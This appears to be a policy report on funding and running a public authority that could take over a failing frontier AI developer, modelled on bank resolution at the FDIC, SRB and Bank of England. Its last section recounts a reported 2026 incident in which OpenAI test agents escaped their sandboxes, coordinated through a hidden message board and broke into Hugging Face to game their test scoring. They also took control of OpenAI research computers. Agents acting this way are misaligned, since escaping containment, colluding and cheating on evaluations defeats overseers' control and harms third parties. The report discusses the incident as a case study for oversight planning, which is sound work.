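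The SRB's budget of €173 million covers everything the agency does. The Single Resolution Board's *Adopting the SRB Budget, Procurement and Establishment Plan 2026* (2025) allots €92.8 million to staff, €28.9 million to buildings, computers and administration, €21.3 million to operations and €30 million to contingencies. Of the 506 posts, 323 are for core business, which means preparing for crises and planning for individual banks, according to the SRB's *Annual Work Programme 2026* (2025). The SRB's *Annual Report 2025* records that the agency approved 102 resolution plans in its 2024 planning cycle, or about one plan for every three core posts. But officials from the national authorities share the work, and their salaries appear in the budgets of 21 countries, so the full cost of bank resolution in the euro area and its partner states is higher than €173 million.

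Britain appears to spend much less. The Bank of England's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) puts the cost of resolution at £22 million in the year to February 2026, up from £20 million the year before. The whole Bank employed an average of 5,770 people and spent £940 million, or about £163,000 per employee. At that rate, £22 million would pay for about 135 people, though this is a rough estimate because the Bank's total spending includes printing banknotes and running payment systems. The Bank can keep its resolution team small because it already employs supervisors, lawyers and market specialists who can help when a bank fails. A separate body, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, pays out insured deposits.

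An AI resolution authority could keep its own staff small in the same way if it belonged to an organisation that already employed AI specialists. A stand-alone body would have to hire them itself, or depend on agencies that might be busy with the same emergency.

### The FDIC's staff cuts

Gentry (2025), in *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, a memo to the agency's board, reports that a reorganisation in 2025 removed 1,272 authorised posts. The memo proposes removing 65 examiner posts in 2026. Excluding the inspector general's office, which has its own budget, the two cuts would reduce authorised staffing from 6,723 to 5,386 (Gentry, 2025; ABA Banking Journal, 2025), a fall of nearly 20 per cent.

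The FDIC's two resolution divisions had 893 posts in the original 2025 budget and have 686 in the new one, a cut of 23 per cent. Of the 207 posts cut, 91 were temporary. The FDIC had created most of the temporary posts to handle the aftermath of three large bank failures in 2023, and there is now less of that work. Permanent posts in the two divisions fell by about 14 per cent, less than in the agency as a whole.

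Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, defended the reductions. In *2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, Hill (2025) describes a review, conducted over several weeks, to find posts the agency could lose without harming its core work. According to Gentry's memo, the FDIC did not expect many bank failures in 2026, though such forecasts are very uncertain.

Vacancies are more concerning than the number of authorised posts. At the end of September 2025, the FDIC division that plans for the largest banks had 250 staff, enough to fill less than four-fifths of the 318 posts it would have in 2026. The division handles the rarest and most complicated cases, and recruits need time to learn a large bank's structure. The FDIC has admitted that staff shortages delayed some of its examinations of Signature Bank before the bank failed in 2023.

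The cuts also matter for the selection tests for an AI authority, because they show that industry funding does not by itself protect an agency's staff. Congress does not fund the FDIC's ordinary operations, so legislators cannot cut its income through the annual budget. Yet many of its employees left through a resignation scheme that covered the whole federal government, and at one point 419 of them were on leave awaiting departure. A statute meant to protect an AI authority's technical team would have to do so directly, for example by setting a minimum number of specialists or exempting them from general hiring freezes.

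### Contractors on call

The FDIC and the SRB both set aside money for surge staff rather than employing enough people year-round to handle their worst cases.

The FDIC has a separate receivership budget of $200 million for 2026, which it cannot spend on ordinary operations. Nearly $174 million of this is for outside contractors, and only about $2 million is for its own employees' pay. The total includes a reserve of about $29 million, not assigned to any division, so that the FDIC can respond quickly to an unexpected failure. The FDIC keeps permanent resolution staff in its ordinary budget because it has to pay them even in a year without failures.

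The SRB can sign consultancy contracts worth up to €50 million in a year if it has to deal with a failing bank, but it can pay out only €15 million of that within the year. In 2025 it committed €350,000 and paid nothing. It spent only €118 million of the €169 million available that year, largely because reserves like this one went unused. It also plans to sign a framework contract for valuation services, worth an estimated €60 million over several years. Such a contract settles terms with suppliers in advance, so officials do not have to run a tender during a crisis.

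An AI authority could copy both arrangements, but contractors would be harder to find. Large accounting firms employ thousands of people who can value a bank's loans. Many of the engineers who can run a frontier model work for the failed developer or its competitors, and the authority could hardly give a competitor's staff access to the weights. Before a takeover, it would need to find suitable people, check them for conflicts of interest and obtain their security clearances.

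### Levies on industry, and the lawsuits over them

Financial firms pay for all three authorities. The FDIC charges insured banks premiums and earns interest on its savings. The SRB collects an annual contribution for its administrative costs, separate from the money for its resolution fund, and receives nothing from the EU budget. In Britain, the Bank of England Levy replaced an older scheme in March 2024. Under the older scheme, banks placed interest-free deposits with the Bank, which invested them and used the income to fund its work.

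Charging companies to fund an authority spares taxpayers the expense and lets the authority plan without waiting for a parliament to vote it money. It also gives every company that pays a reason to challenge the bill, as the SRB has found with contributions to its resolution fund.

EU law gave the SRB eight years, from 2016 to 2023, to build the fund up to at least 1 per cent of covered deposits (those protected by deposit insurance). In any one year, the SRB could in principle collect no more than an eighth (12.5 per cent) of the target. It can meet both rules only if the target stays roughly constant. Suppose the forecast target is €60 billion for the first four years and €80 billion for the last four. The SRB can then collect at most €7.5 billion a year for four years and €10 billion a year for the next four. The total is €70 billion, which is €10 billion short of the final target.

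Covered deposits grew sharply during the Covid pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) chose to exceed the cap on its annual levy to reach its funding target. In April 2024 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the 2022 levy on the bank Dexia because it breached the cap. The court later ruled against the SRB on the same ground in dozens of cases about the levies for 2020, 2022 and 2023. The SRB's *Final Annual Accounts 2025* also list 22 cases in which the court annulled the 2021 levy because the SRB had not properly explained its target for that year. The SRB reissued those decisions with fuller reasons, and 18 of the institutions sued again. The SRB has also won cases, particularly about the levies for 2016, 2018 and 2019.

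The SRB appealed to the Court of Justice against the rulings on the cap. In September 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the court's judges, recommended that they reject a group of these appeals (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Spielmann*, 2026). He accepted that the SRB could not have reached its target within the cap, but concluded that the cap was still binding. He also criticised the Council regulation on how to calculate each bank's share, because the main law had not explained why the Council, rather than the Commission, should write it. In addition, for part of the levy the Council had compared banks only with others in the same country, which the main law did not provide for. He proposed leaving the old levies in force for up to 30 months after the judgment, while the SRB adopts lawful replacements. His opinion does not bind the court,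 which had not yet ruled when he gave it.

At the end of 2025, 121 cases about the levies were pending. The SRB had set aside about €3.2 billion, or roughly 4 per cent of the fund, nearly all of it for possible repayments. Losing them would therefore be expensive, but the SRB could still handle a bank failure.

An AI levy would be more prone to this problem, because the industry's revenue changes much faster than bank deposits. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. If a statute tied a fund's target size to revenue and also capped each year's contributions, the two rules could conflict almost immediately. Legislators could avoid this by setting the target as a fixed sum and stating which rule prevails.

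### The money for a bank takeover

The United States has separate arrangements for ordinary banks and for the large financial groups that come under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. For ordinary banks, the FDIC uses the Deposit Insurance Fund, which held about $150 billion in late 2025, and can also borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury. After the systemic risk exception was used in 2023, the FDIC charged banks a special fee of about 13.4 basis points a year on uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A bank with $15 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid about $13.4 million a year. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* that by June 2026 the FDIC considered the fund healthy enough to propose cutting premiums.

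Title II forbids the FDIC to use that money for a large financial group and provides the Orderly Liquidation Fund instead. The fund contains no savings, so the FDIC borrows from the Treasury after taking over a company. In the first 30 days it can borrow up to 10 per cent of the total assets in the company's latest accounts. After that, the limit is 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC repays the Treasury by selling assets. If that is not enough, it first recovers money from creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation, and then charges other large financial companies. Nobody has yet tested whether the borrowing works smoothly.

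The EU built up its Single Resolution Fund in advance. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) announced that the fund held more than €81 billion at the end of 2025 and that, because it was still at its target, banks will probably pay nothing into it for a third year running. About €45 billion was in cash and most of the rest in bonds. About €8.6 billion of the total is collateral for promises to pay, which banks could give in place of part of their contributions. The fund's investments earned €1.2 billion in 2025, about ten times what the SRB spent on its own operations.

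The SRB uses this money only after options such as bail-in, according to A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026). Before the fund can help cover a bank's losses, investors must normally bear losses equal to at least 8 per cent of the bank's total liabilities and capital. The fund can then contribute up to 5 per cent of the same total. The SRB can also borrow, or charge banks after a failure, but the member states' agreements to lend to the fund expired at the end of 2023.

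Britain collects the money after a bank fails. Under the Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025, the Bank of England can require the Financial Services Compensation Scheme to provide new capital for a failing bank, for example while transferring it to a buyer or a bridge company. The scheme then recovers the cost from other banks. The government intended the Act mainly for smaller banks, which have too little debt suitable for a bail-in. Banks avoid tying up money in a fund for years, but they may have to pay during a crisis, when they can least afford it.

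All these arrangements work partly because a failed bank usually has valuable assets to sell. An authority can pay depositors billions and recover most of it by selling the bank's loans. Money spent on a failed AI developer's electricity and wages would be much harder to recover. The authority would get it back only if customers kept paying or a buyer wanted the business, and the models would lose value in the meantime.

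### Illustration: Anthropic under public control

The following calculation uses Anthropic only because its figures are public. It is an illustration, not a forecast that the company will fail.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion. If a resolution authority took control and half the revenue disappeared because customers moved to competitors, while costs stayed the same, the authority would have to cover a shortfall of about $9.1 billion a quarter, or $3 billion a month.

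The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Fall in revenue | Monthly gap if costs stay the same | Monthly gap if costs fall by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | $1.6 billion | None (surplus of $0.3 billion) |
| 50 per cent | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 100 per cent | $5.9 billion | $3.9 billion |

An authority could cut costs by halting the training of new models, but only if it could also stop paying for the computing power. Anthropic has about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Bankruptcy law usually lets a failed company give up burdensome contracts, leaving suppliers with a claim for damages. The FDIC has a similar power as receiver, and an AI authority would need one too. It would have to choose carefully which contracts to give up, because inference for hospitals and other essential customers might run on the same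 computers as training.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a dangerous developer. If officials took every model offline, revenue would stop at once, while staff, security and most contracts would still cost money. The gap might therefore be widest in the case least like a bank failure. Operating costs also include non-cash items such as pay in shares, so the authority's immediate bill could be lower than the table's figures. But the authority might have to replace that pay with cash to persuade researchers to stay.

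A $3 billion monthly gap would not be unusual for the industry. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Its existing funds and investors therefore cover about $3.6 billion a month in ordinary business. If OpenAI's revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, the gap would reach about $5.3 billion a month. The two companies' losses are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure is adjusted.

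### What a levy could pay for

A levy could easily cover running costs on the scale of the FDIC's. Multiplying the third-quarter figures by four gives the two companies a combined annual revenue of $108 billion. The $311 million budget of the FDIC's resolution divisions is about 0.3 per cent of that, and the broader figure of $485 million is about 0.45 per cent. These budgets are for a bank authority and do not include the cost of the engineers, computing power and secure facilities that an AI authority would need.

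The statute would need its own definition of revenue. A company that sells models through a partner, such as a cloud provider, can record either the customer's full payment or only its own share as revenue. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), Axios reports that a widely quoted figure for OpenAI had been adjusted to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. If a levy were based on revenue as each company normally reports it, Anthropic could be charged more than OpenAI for an identical sale.

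A more serious problem is that so few companies would pay the levy. In 2017 the SRB collected money for its fund from 3,512 institutions, so it could lose any one of them without much effect on its income. On the figures above, Anthropic would pay about 63 per cent of a levy on the two companies, so the authority could lose most of its income just as it took control of Anthropic. It would help to include Google and other large developers, to collect each year's levy in advance, or to charge for the use of advanced chips, as New Consensus proposes.

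Saving up for a takeover would be much more expensive. Covering a $3 billion monthly gap for six months would take $18 billion. To save that over eight years, as the SRB did with its fund, the two companies would have to pay $2.25 billion a year, or about 2 per cent of their current revenue. They could probably afford it, but the authority might need the money long before the eighth year. If the authority instead collected the money after a failure, as Britain does, it would have to bill a few competitors for $18 billion when they might be losing money themselves.

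Borrowing from the treasury is therefore the most practical way to begin, but the limits in Title II would be a poor fit for an AI developer. A company with $100 billion of assets on its balance sheet could borrow $10 billion in the first month, enough to cover a $3 billion monthly gap for a little over three months. After that, the limit would depend on the assets' sale value, which might fall every month as models and chips age. An AI statute could instead base the limit on the cost of keeping essential services running and the weights secure, require the treasury to approve each extension, and recover any loss from the industry over many years.

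A dangerous but solvent developer might need no public money at first. Its cash and revenue from any services still running could pay the bills, and the authority would borrow only if these ran out. The owners might later claim back part of the developer's money that had been spent, particularly if a court found the takeover unnecessary. The government would then have to pay, since it would be hard to justify charging other developers for an official mistake.

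## How the three authorities performed when banks failed

The FDIC, the SRB and the Bank of England have all dealt with failing banks within days, usually by finding a buyer. None has resolved any of the 30 or so very large banks whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system. When one of these banks, Credit Suisse, came close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a merger instead.

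| Bank | Assets | Date | What the authorities did | Buyer | Cost to public or industry funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular | About €147 billion | 7 June 2017 | Wrote off shares and some bonds, then sold the bank | Santander, for €1 | None |
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | 10 March 2023 | Ran a bridge bank for two weeks, then sold it | First Citizens | $19.0 billion, including Signature Bank |
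| Silicon Valley Bank UK | About £8.8 billion | 13 March 2023 | Sold the bank over a weekend | HSBC, for £1 | None |
| Credit Suisse | About CHF 530 billion | 19 March 2023 | Arranged a merger outside resolution | UBS, for CHF 3 billion | Large loans and guarantees, but no final loss |
| First Republic | $229 billion | 1 May 2023 | Sold the bank on the day it closed | JPMorgan Chase | About $13 billion (first estimate) |

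### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the cash of technology start-ups. Insurance covered less than a tenth of its deposits, and rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it needed new capital to cover its losses, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. The FDIC learned on Thursday that SVB might fail, and California's regulator closed it on Friday, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024).

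At first, the FDIC moved only SVB's insured deposits into a new institution. Businesses with larger balances did not know when they would get the rest of their money, and runs began at similar banks. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, and the Treasury Secretary used the systemic risk exception so that the FDIC could guarantee every deposit at both banks. The FDIC then put SVB's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank, and on 26 March it agreed to sell the deposits and loans to First Citizens.

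The FDIC's annual report for 2025 estimates that the two failures cost the Deposit Insurance Fund $19.0 billion, of which $16.7 billion came from protecting uninsured deposits. The FDIC charged the $16.7 billion to 110 banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guarantee had probably prevented further instability, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in January 2025. GAO also warned that banks and depositors may take more risks if they expect similar help in future. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) is more doubtful that the guarantee was needed, observing that the two failures posed little danger in themselves and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals without help.

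First Republic lost deposits in the same panic but lasted another seven weeks, so the FDIC had more time to prepare. It began looking for buyers on 27 April and sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase on 1 May, without using the systemic risk exception. The sale was orderly but expensive, and it added to the size of JPMorgan, which was already the country's largest bank.

The FDIC also needed far more cash than it eventually lost. The three failed banks had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve, and the FDIC assumed $273 billion of this debt, according to *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025). The FDIC took nearly nine months to repay it, and the Federal Reserve's penalty rate alone cost the Deposit Insurance Fund about $1 billion.

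### What the inspector general found

The FDIC had planned for banks to fail much more slowly. Under its model timeline, it would put a bank on watch up to 540 days before failure, step up monitoring at 270 days and use the last 90 days for detailed preparation. But it had only one day to prepare for SVB's failure, two for Signature's and four for First Republic's. The FDIC Office of Inspector General acknowledges that the agency resolved all three banks, but concludes that it was not ready to do so efficiently.

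One reason was a staff shortage. At the end of 2022, the division responsible for the largest banks had 286 employees for 341 authorised posts. The branch that prepares for failures had 28 vacancies among 97 posts in February 2023. In a 2022 draft estimate, the shortfall for handling a large regional bank was 66 people, including 26 for external communications and 23 for keeping the bank running.

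The plans were also late or missing. The FDIC had suspended resolution plan filings in 2018 and resumed them for the largest banks in 2021. Signature failed before its first plan was due. SVB filed a plan in December 2022, but the division that sells failed banks got access to it only the day before SVB closed. One official said the plan was not of the best quality.

The FDIC's two resolution divisions had not recently rehearsed a large failure together. In November 2022, one of them had discussed three questions about Signature and concluded that liquidation was the likely outcome. When the banks failed, staff from both divisions worked through nights and weekends, but they sometimes duplicated work or sent the banks conflicting requests for data. Officials had also identified 15 significant gaps in the FDIC's technology for large failures. In 2023, the agency managed partly by relying on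 the failed banks' systems and employees.

In April 2023, GAO found that supervisors had not taken stronger action against SVB and Signature in time. A resolution authority depends on supervisors for early warning, so it has less time to prepare when they are slow to escalate.

### Banco Popular and Silicon Valley Bank UK

Banco Popular was a large Spanish bank weakened by bad property loans. Depositors withdrew billions of euros in the spring of 2017, and on 6 June the bank could no longer be sure of paying them the next day. The European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. Spain's resolution authority held an auction that night, and Santander made the only bid. By the next morning the SRB had adopted the resolution scheme and the Commission had endorsed it, and Banco Popular's branches opened as usual.

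In its 2016 plan for Banco Popular, the SRB had favoured bail-in. But turning bonds into shares would not have replaced the cash that depositors were taking out, so the SRB sold the bank to Santander instead. The SRB wiped out the shareholders and about €2 billion of bonds, and drew nothing from its resolution fund. Santander raised about €7 billion from its own shareholders to strengthen the combined bank.

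Investors argued for years that the SRB had given away a solvent bank. A hurried valuation had put the bank's value between minus €8.2 billion and plus €1.3 billion, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. The SRB decided in 2020 that the investors would also have lost everything in insolvency and were owed no compensation. The EU's General Court upheld the resolution in 2022. But the European Court of Auditors had reported at the end of 2017 that the SRB was short of staff and still had much work to do on its plans for other banks.

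The Bank of England also abandoned its plan when SVB's British subsidiary failed. The subsidiary was small enough for ordinary bank insolvency, and on Friday 10 March 2023 the Bank said it intended to use that procedure. Depositors would have received up to £85,000 each within days, but many technology companies had much more than that in their accounts and needed it to pay wages. Officials looked for a buyer over the weekend. Early on Monday, the Bank used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, after writing off some of the subsidiary's own bonds.

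The sale protected every depositor and cost taxpayers nothing. But it depended on HSBC, which provided about £2 billion of cash and received an exemption from the rules that separate high-street banking from riskier business. Without a buyer, the Bank would have had no ready source of new capital for such a small bank. The Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025 later created one.

### Credit Suisse

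Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals and losses, and clients had been withdrawing large sums since the autumn of 2022. The withdrawals accelerated when SVB's failure unsettled markets. The Swiss central bank offered a loan of up to CHF 50 billion on the night of 15 March 2023, but the offer did not restore confidence. On Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS, the country's other very large bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

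Switzerland's supervisor and resolution authority, FINMA, had approved Credit Suisse's emergency plans a year earlier. The main resolution strategy was a bail-in of the parent company's bonds, after which Credit Suisse would have continued as an independent bank. The Financial Stability Board later found that the Swiss authorities could have carried it out. The authorities preferred a merger because it offered immediate certainty. They feared that imposing losses on bondholders would spread the panic, and doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own. Officials at the US Securities and Exchange Commission also saw problems under American securities law with converting bonds held by US investors.

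The merger also required extraordinary measures. Shareholders of both banks lost their vote on it, and the authorities set competition law aside (Zhang, 2026, *Too Scared to Use*). The state agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on certain assets. FINMA wrote off about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, even though shareholders received CHF 3 billion. In most failures, shareholders lose everything before bondholders take losses. In October 2025, a Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

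UBS ended the state's guarantee after five months without using it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that Credit Suisse's management was mainly to blame for the bank's collapse, and that the authorities had prevented a global financial crisis. It also criticised FINMA for relaxing Credit Suisse's capital requirements years earlier. The merger left Switzerland with one giant bank and no other Swiss bank large enough to buy it if it fails.

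### Why officials avoided the Dodd-Frank tools

Zhang uses the events of 2023 to argue that the system built after 2008 has two flaws. The first is that resolution, which takes over one company at a time, works only when the trouble is limited to that company. In a general panic, depositors everywhere wonder whether their bank is next, and only a measure that covers all banks will reassure them. The Federal Reserve provided one in March 2023 by offering one-year loans to any eligible bank that could pledge suitable securities. Zhang finds the same pattern in two earlier crises. In 1933, the government closed every bank, reopened those it judged sound and introduced deposit insurance. In 2008, loans to whole markets worked better than rescues of individual firms.

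The second flaw is that officials are reluctant to try an untested tool in a panic. In the first days of a crisis, they cannot tell whether one bank or the whole system is in trouble, and powerful investors are demanding a rescue. Zhang treats Credit Suisse as the clearest evidence, because its problems were specific to that bank and resolution should have suited them.

SVB is weaker evidence for the argument than Credit Suisse. The FDIC did resolve SVB, through ordinary receivership. Title II could have applied only to SVB's parent company, and taking over the parent would not have protected the depositors. The plan SVB had filed with the FDIC listed a sale of the whole bank as an option, which is close to what happened two weeks after the bank failed. Zhang is right that the plan had no way to stop other banks' customers from panicking in the meantime.

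To give officials practice, Zhang would lower the asset threshold for the Dodd-Frank regime from $250 billion to perhaps $25 billion, which would bring in at least 85 bank holding companies. But a successful takeover of a $25 billion company might not reassure anyone about a company a hundred times larger. Zhang accepts that practice on very small banks would prove little, and suggests a threshold between $10 billion and $50 billion as a compromise.

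### Whether plans made a difference

In a speech to banking lawyers, Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould (2026) argued that the plans banks file with the FDIC had not prevented large losses from SVB and First Republic, and that there was no clear evidence that they had helped in any large resolution. Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board, also questioned whether the agency has legal authority to demand them. He thinks the plans are compliance documents too long to use in an emergency, and that the FDIC should work out for itself how to resolve a bank.

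Gould cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more over the past 15 years than it should have, with $41 billion due to new inefficiencies. Gould worries that planning helped make resolution less efficient, but the estimate doesn't show that it did. The 2023 failures are also a poor test of whether good plans help, since Signature had no plan and the people selling SVB had barely seen the one it filed.

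Across these cases, the authorities changed their plans at the last moment. The SRB replaced a bail-in with a sale, the Bank of England replaced insolvency with a sale, and the Swiss replaced a bail-in with a merger. The FDIC began by protecting only SVB's insured depositors and reversed that decision within two days. A detailed plan for one outcome would therefore have had limited use. Up-to-date lists of key staff, suppliers, contracts and computer systems would have been useful under any of these strategies, and officials cannot easily compile them in a weekend.

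### Reforms and rehearsals

The FDIC has moved in this direction. Hill, then the acting chairman, argued in October 2025 that a weekend sale is usually the best outcome because a bridge bank loses customers and value like a "melting ice cube". The FDIC has built a model that compares bids in hours instead of days, trained a reserve of staff from other divisions and started pre-approving non-bank investors as bidders. It also wants to be able to raise cash quickly by selling securities, backed by a failed bank's assets, to a government financing bank. It raised $93 billion this way after the 2023 failures, but the first sale took six months.

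In June 2026, the FDIC proposed to cut more than half of what banks must put in their resolution plans. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), banks would no longer have to invent failure scenarios or recommend a strategy. They would instead have to map their computer systems and give the daily cut-off times for processing payments, so that the FDIC would know when it could stop money from moving. The FDIC would also stop reviewing whether plans are credible and stop expecting banks to undergo tests of their capabilities.

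A companion proposal would reward some testing instead of requiring it. A large bank would pay slightly lower insurance premiums if it showed that it could quickly fill a virtual data room, the secure website where bidders inspect a company's records. It would get a second discount for agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to certain data and systems, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Because the scheme would be voluntary, the banks least able to pass may decline to take part.

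Both resolution divisions lost more than a fifth of their staff in 2025 through the departures described earlier, American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports. In March 2026, the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2026) listed readiness for resolutions among the agency's eight main challenges. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025) notes that regulators have found fewer weaknesses in the largest groups' plans in recent years, though the FDIC was still developing its alternative to bankruptcy.

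The authorities in Europe are testing more. In 2025, the SRB and the national authorities set up a common framework for testing whether banks could be resolved, and the SRB began on-site inspections, according to *SRB 2025 Annual Report stresses progress on crisis readiness*. The Bank of England has updated its guides to resolution since 2023, and its third assessment of the largest British banks will include the simulated resolution described earlier. In June 2025, senior officials from the United States, Britain and the euro area met in Brussels to rehearse the failure of a global bank.

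These exercises can reveal missing data, unclear roles and legal obstacles while there is time to fix them, but they cannot reproduce the pressure that led the Swiss to drop a plan they had already approved. Until one of the authorities resolves a bank of that size, investors have reason to doubt that any of them would.

### A failed developer without a buyer

All five banks in the table, and Signature, went to a larger or healthier bank that already held a licence and understood the business. A frontier AI developer would have few such buyers, because only a handful of companies have the computing power and staff to run its models. Most of them are direct competitors, and selling to one would concentrate the technology further, much as the Credit Suisse merger concentrated Swiss banking. The authority might also have to rule out foreign buyers and any company that could not protect the weights.

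Bidders for a failed AI developer would struggle to judge its value. Banco Popular's valuers produced estimates that were up to €9.5 billion apart, even though they were working with ordinary loans and familiar methods. A developer's value depends on whether its researchers stay and how soon its models become obsolete. A developer that showed competitors its training methods would also be giving away part of what it was selling, whereas a bank can show bidders its loan files without losing the loans. An AI authority could approve bidders in advance, as the FDIC does. It could also have independent experts examine the technology on the bidders' behalf.

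If investors lost faith in the whole industry, the likely buyers might also be short of money. Zhang's argument about panics would then apply, because taking over one developer would do little to persuade investors to keep funding the others. If the authority had stepped in because of a danger, it might not want a sale until it understood what had gone wrong, which could take months.

An AI authority would therefore have to prepare seriously for running a company itself, which bank authorities try to avoid. The FDIC ran SVB's bridge bank for only about two weeks, but it ran IndyMac, a Californian lender that failed in July 2008, for eight months before completing a sale. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion from IndyMac in the first two weeks of FDIC control. A developer's customers and researchers might leave just as quickly, while the authority kept paying for computing power.

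Alternatively, an authority could move the customers to new suppliers without selling the company. The FDIC sometimes does the equivalent by transferring a failed bank's insured deposits to another bank and liquidating the rest. An AI authority could arrange in advance for other developers to take over inference for hospitals and other essential users, then secure or destroy the failed company's weights. This would work only if those users had already tested a second model and the other developers had computing power to spare. The authority would need to check both regularly, since neither could be arranged over a weekend.

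## The technical work of taking control of an AI developer

No public body has ever taken over a frontier AI developer, so no tested procedure exists. The steps below are based on how developers run their systems and on events in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company and OpenAI had to regain control of its computers. In the first hours, an authority would have to stop anyone from copying or misusing the model weights. In the first days, it would choose what to pause and what to keep running. It would then need weeks to test the models and decide the company's future.

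### Why owning the company does not give control of it

When the FDIC closes a bank, it mostly takes over records. A deposit is an entry in the bank's ledger, and a loan is a contract with a repayment history. Officials can use the files to estimate roughly what both are worth. A dismissed manager who kept a copy of the loan book could not collect the repayments, because borrowers owe them to whoever legally owns the loans.

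A dismissed engineer with a copy of the model weights could still run the model. Access to the developer's own copies is controlled through administrator accounts, many of which belong to software rather than people, because programs use them to start other programs, move files and release new models. A court order naming a new owner doesn't change these accounts, so the authority has to find each one and take it over, with help from people who know the systems.

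The legal rights may also be narrower than they look. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, point out that companies often train models on data whose owners restrict its use, and that bankruptcy does not expand a company's rights. Some licences cannot pass to a buyer without the licensor's consent. The article deals with companies that build on other firms' models, but a frontier developer that licenses data or software could have the same problem. It also describes the 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai, which was accused of passing off the work of human programmers as AI, an accusation that accountants alone could not have settled.

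Some of what a developer's employees know is not written down. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that the state can seize computers and code but not the judgment of the people who use them. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, government pressure makes employees work more slowly, a few key researchers leave, and the state is left with a company that has fallen behind its competitors. The argument is strongest for a government that wants to keep building better models. An authority that wants only to guard the weights and run existing models for a few months needs less of this unwritten knowledge, though it still has to learn which systems depend on which.

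### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Each was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They attacked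 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could get a passing score by cheating.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They later gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signals or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

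| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team observed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
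| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July with tighter restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | Another alert led staff to stop the tests |
| 23–29 July | None reported | OpenAI locked the weights of the main model's family, then found a copy it had missed |

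A takeover team that arrived on 12 July and relied on a briefing from managers would have heard nothing about the attack. To find it, the team would have had to connect the earlier alerts. Each looked like a limited security problem, but together they showed agents from separate tests cooperating and repeatedly getting round their restrictions. Some employees knew about the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July outage did not know it existed or why it mattered. A takeover team should therefore read recent incident reports on arrival, including those for closed cases, and question the people who wrote them.

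The team would also have had to do more than close the route the agents were using. On 5 July, OpenAI closed that route and then restarted the tests, and within about a day agents had found another. To end the attack, the team would have had to stop the tests, cut the research computers' internet connections, remove the access the agents had gained and shut down every running copy of the main model.

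### The first hours

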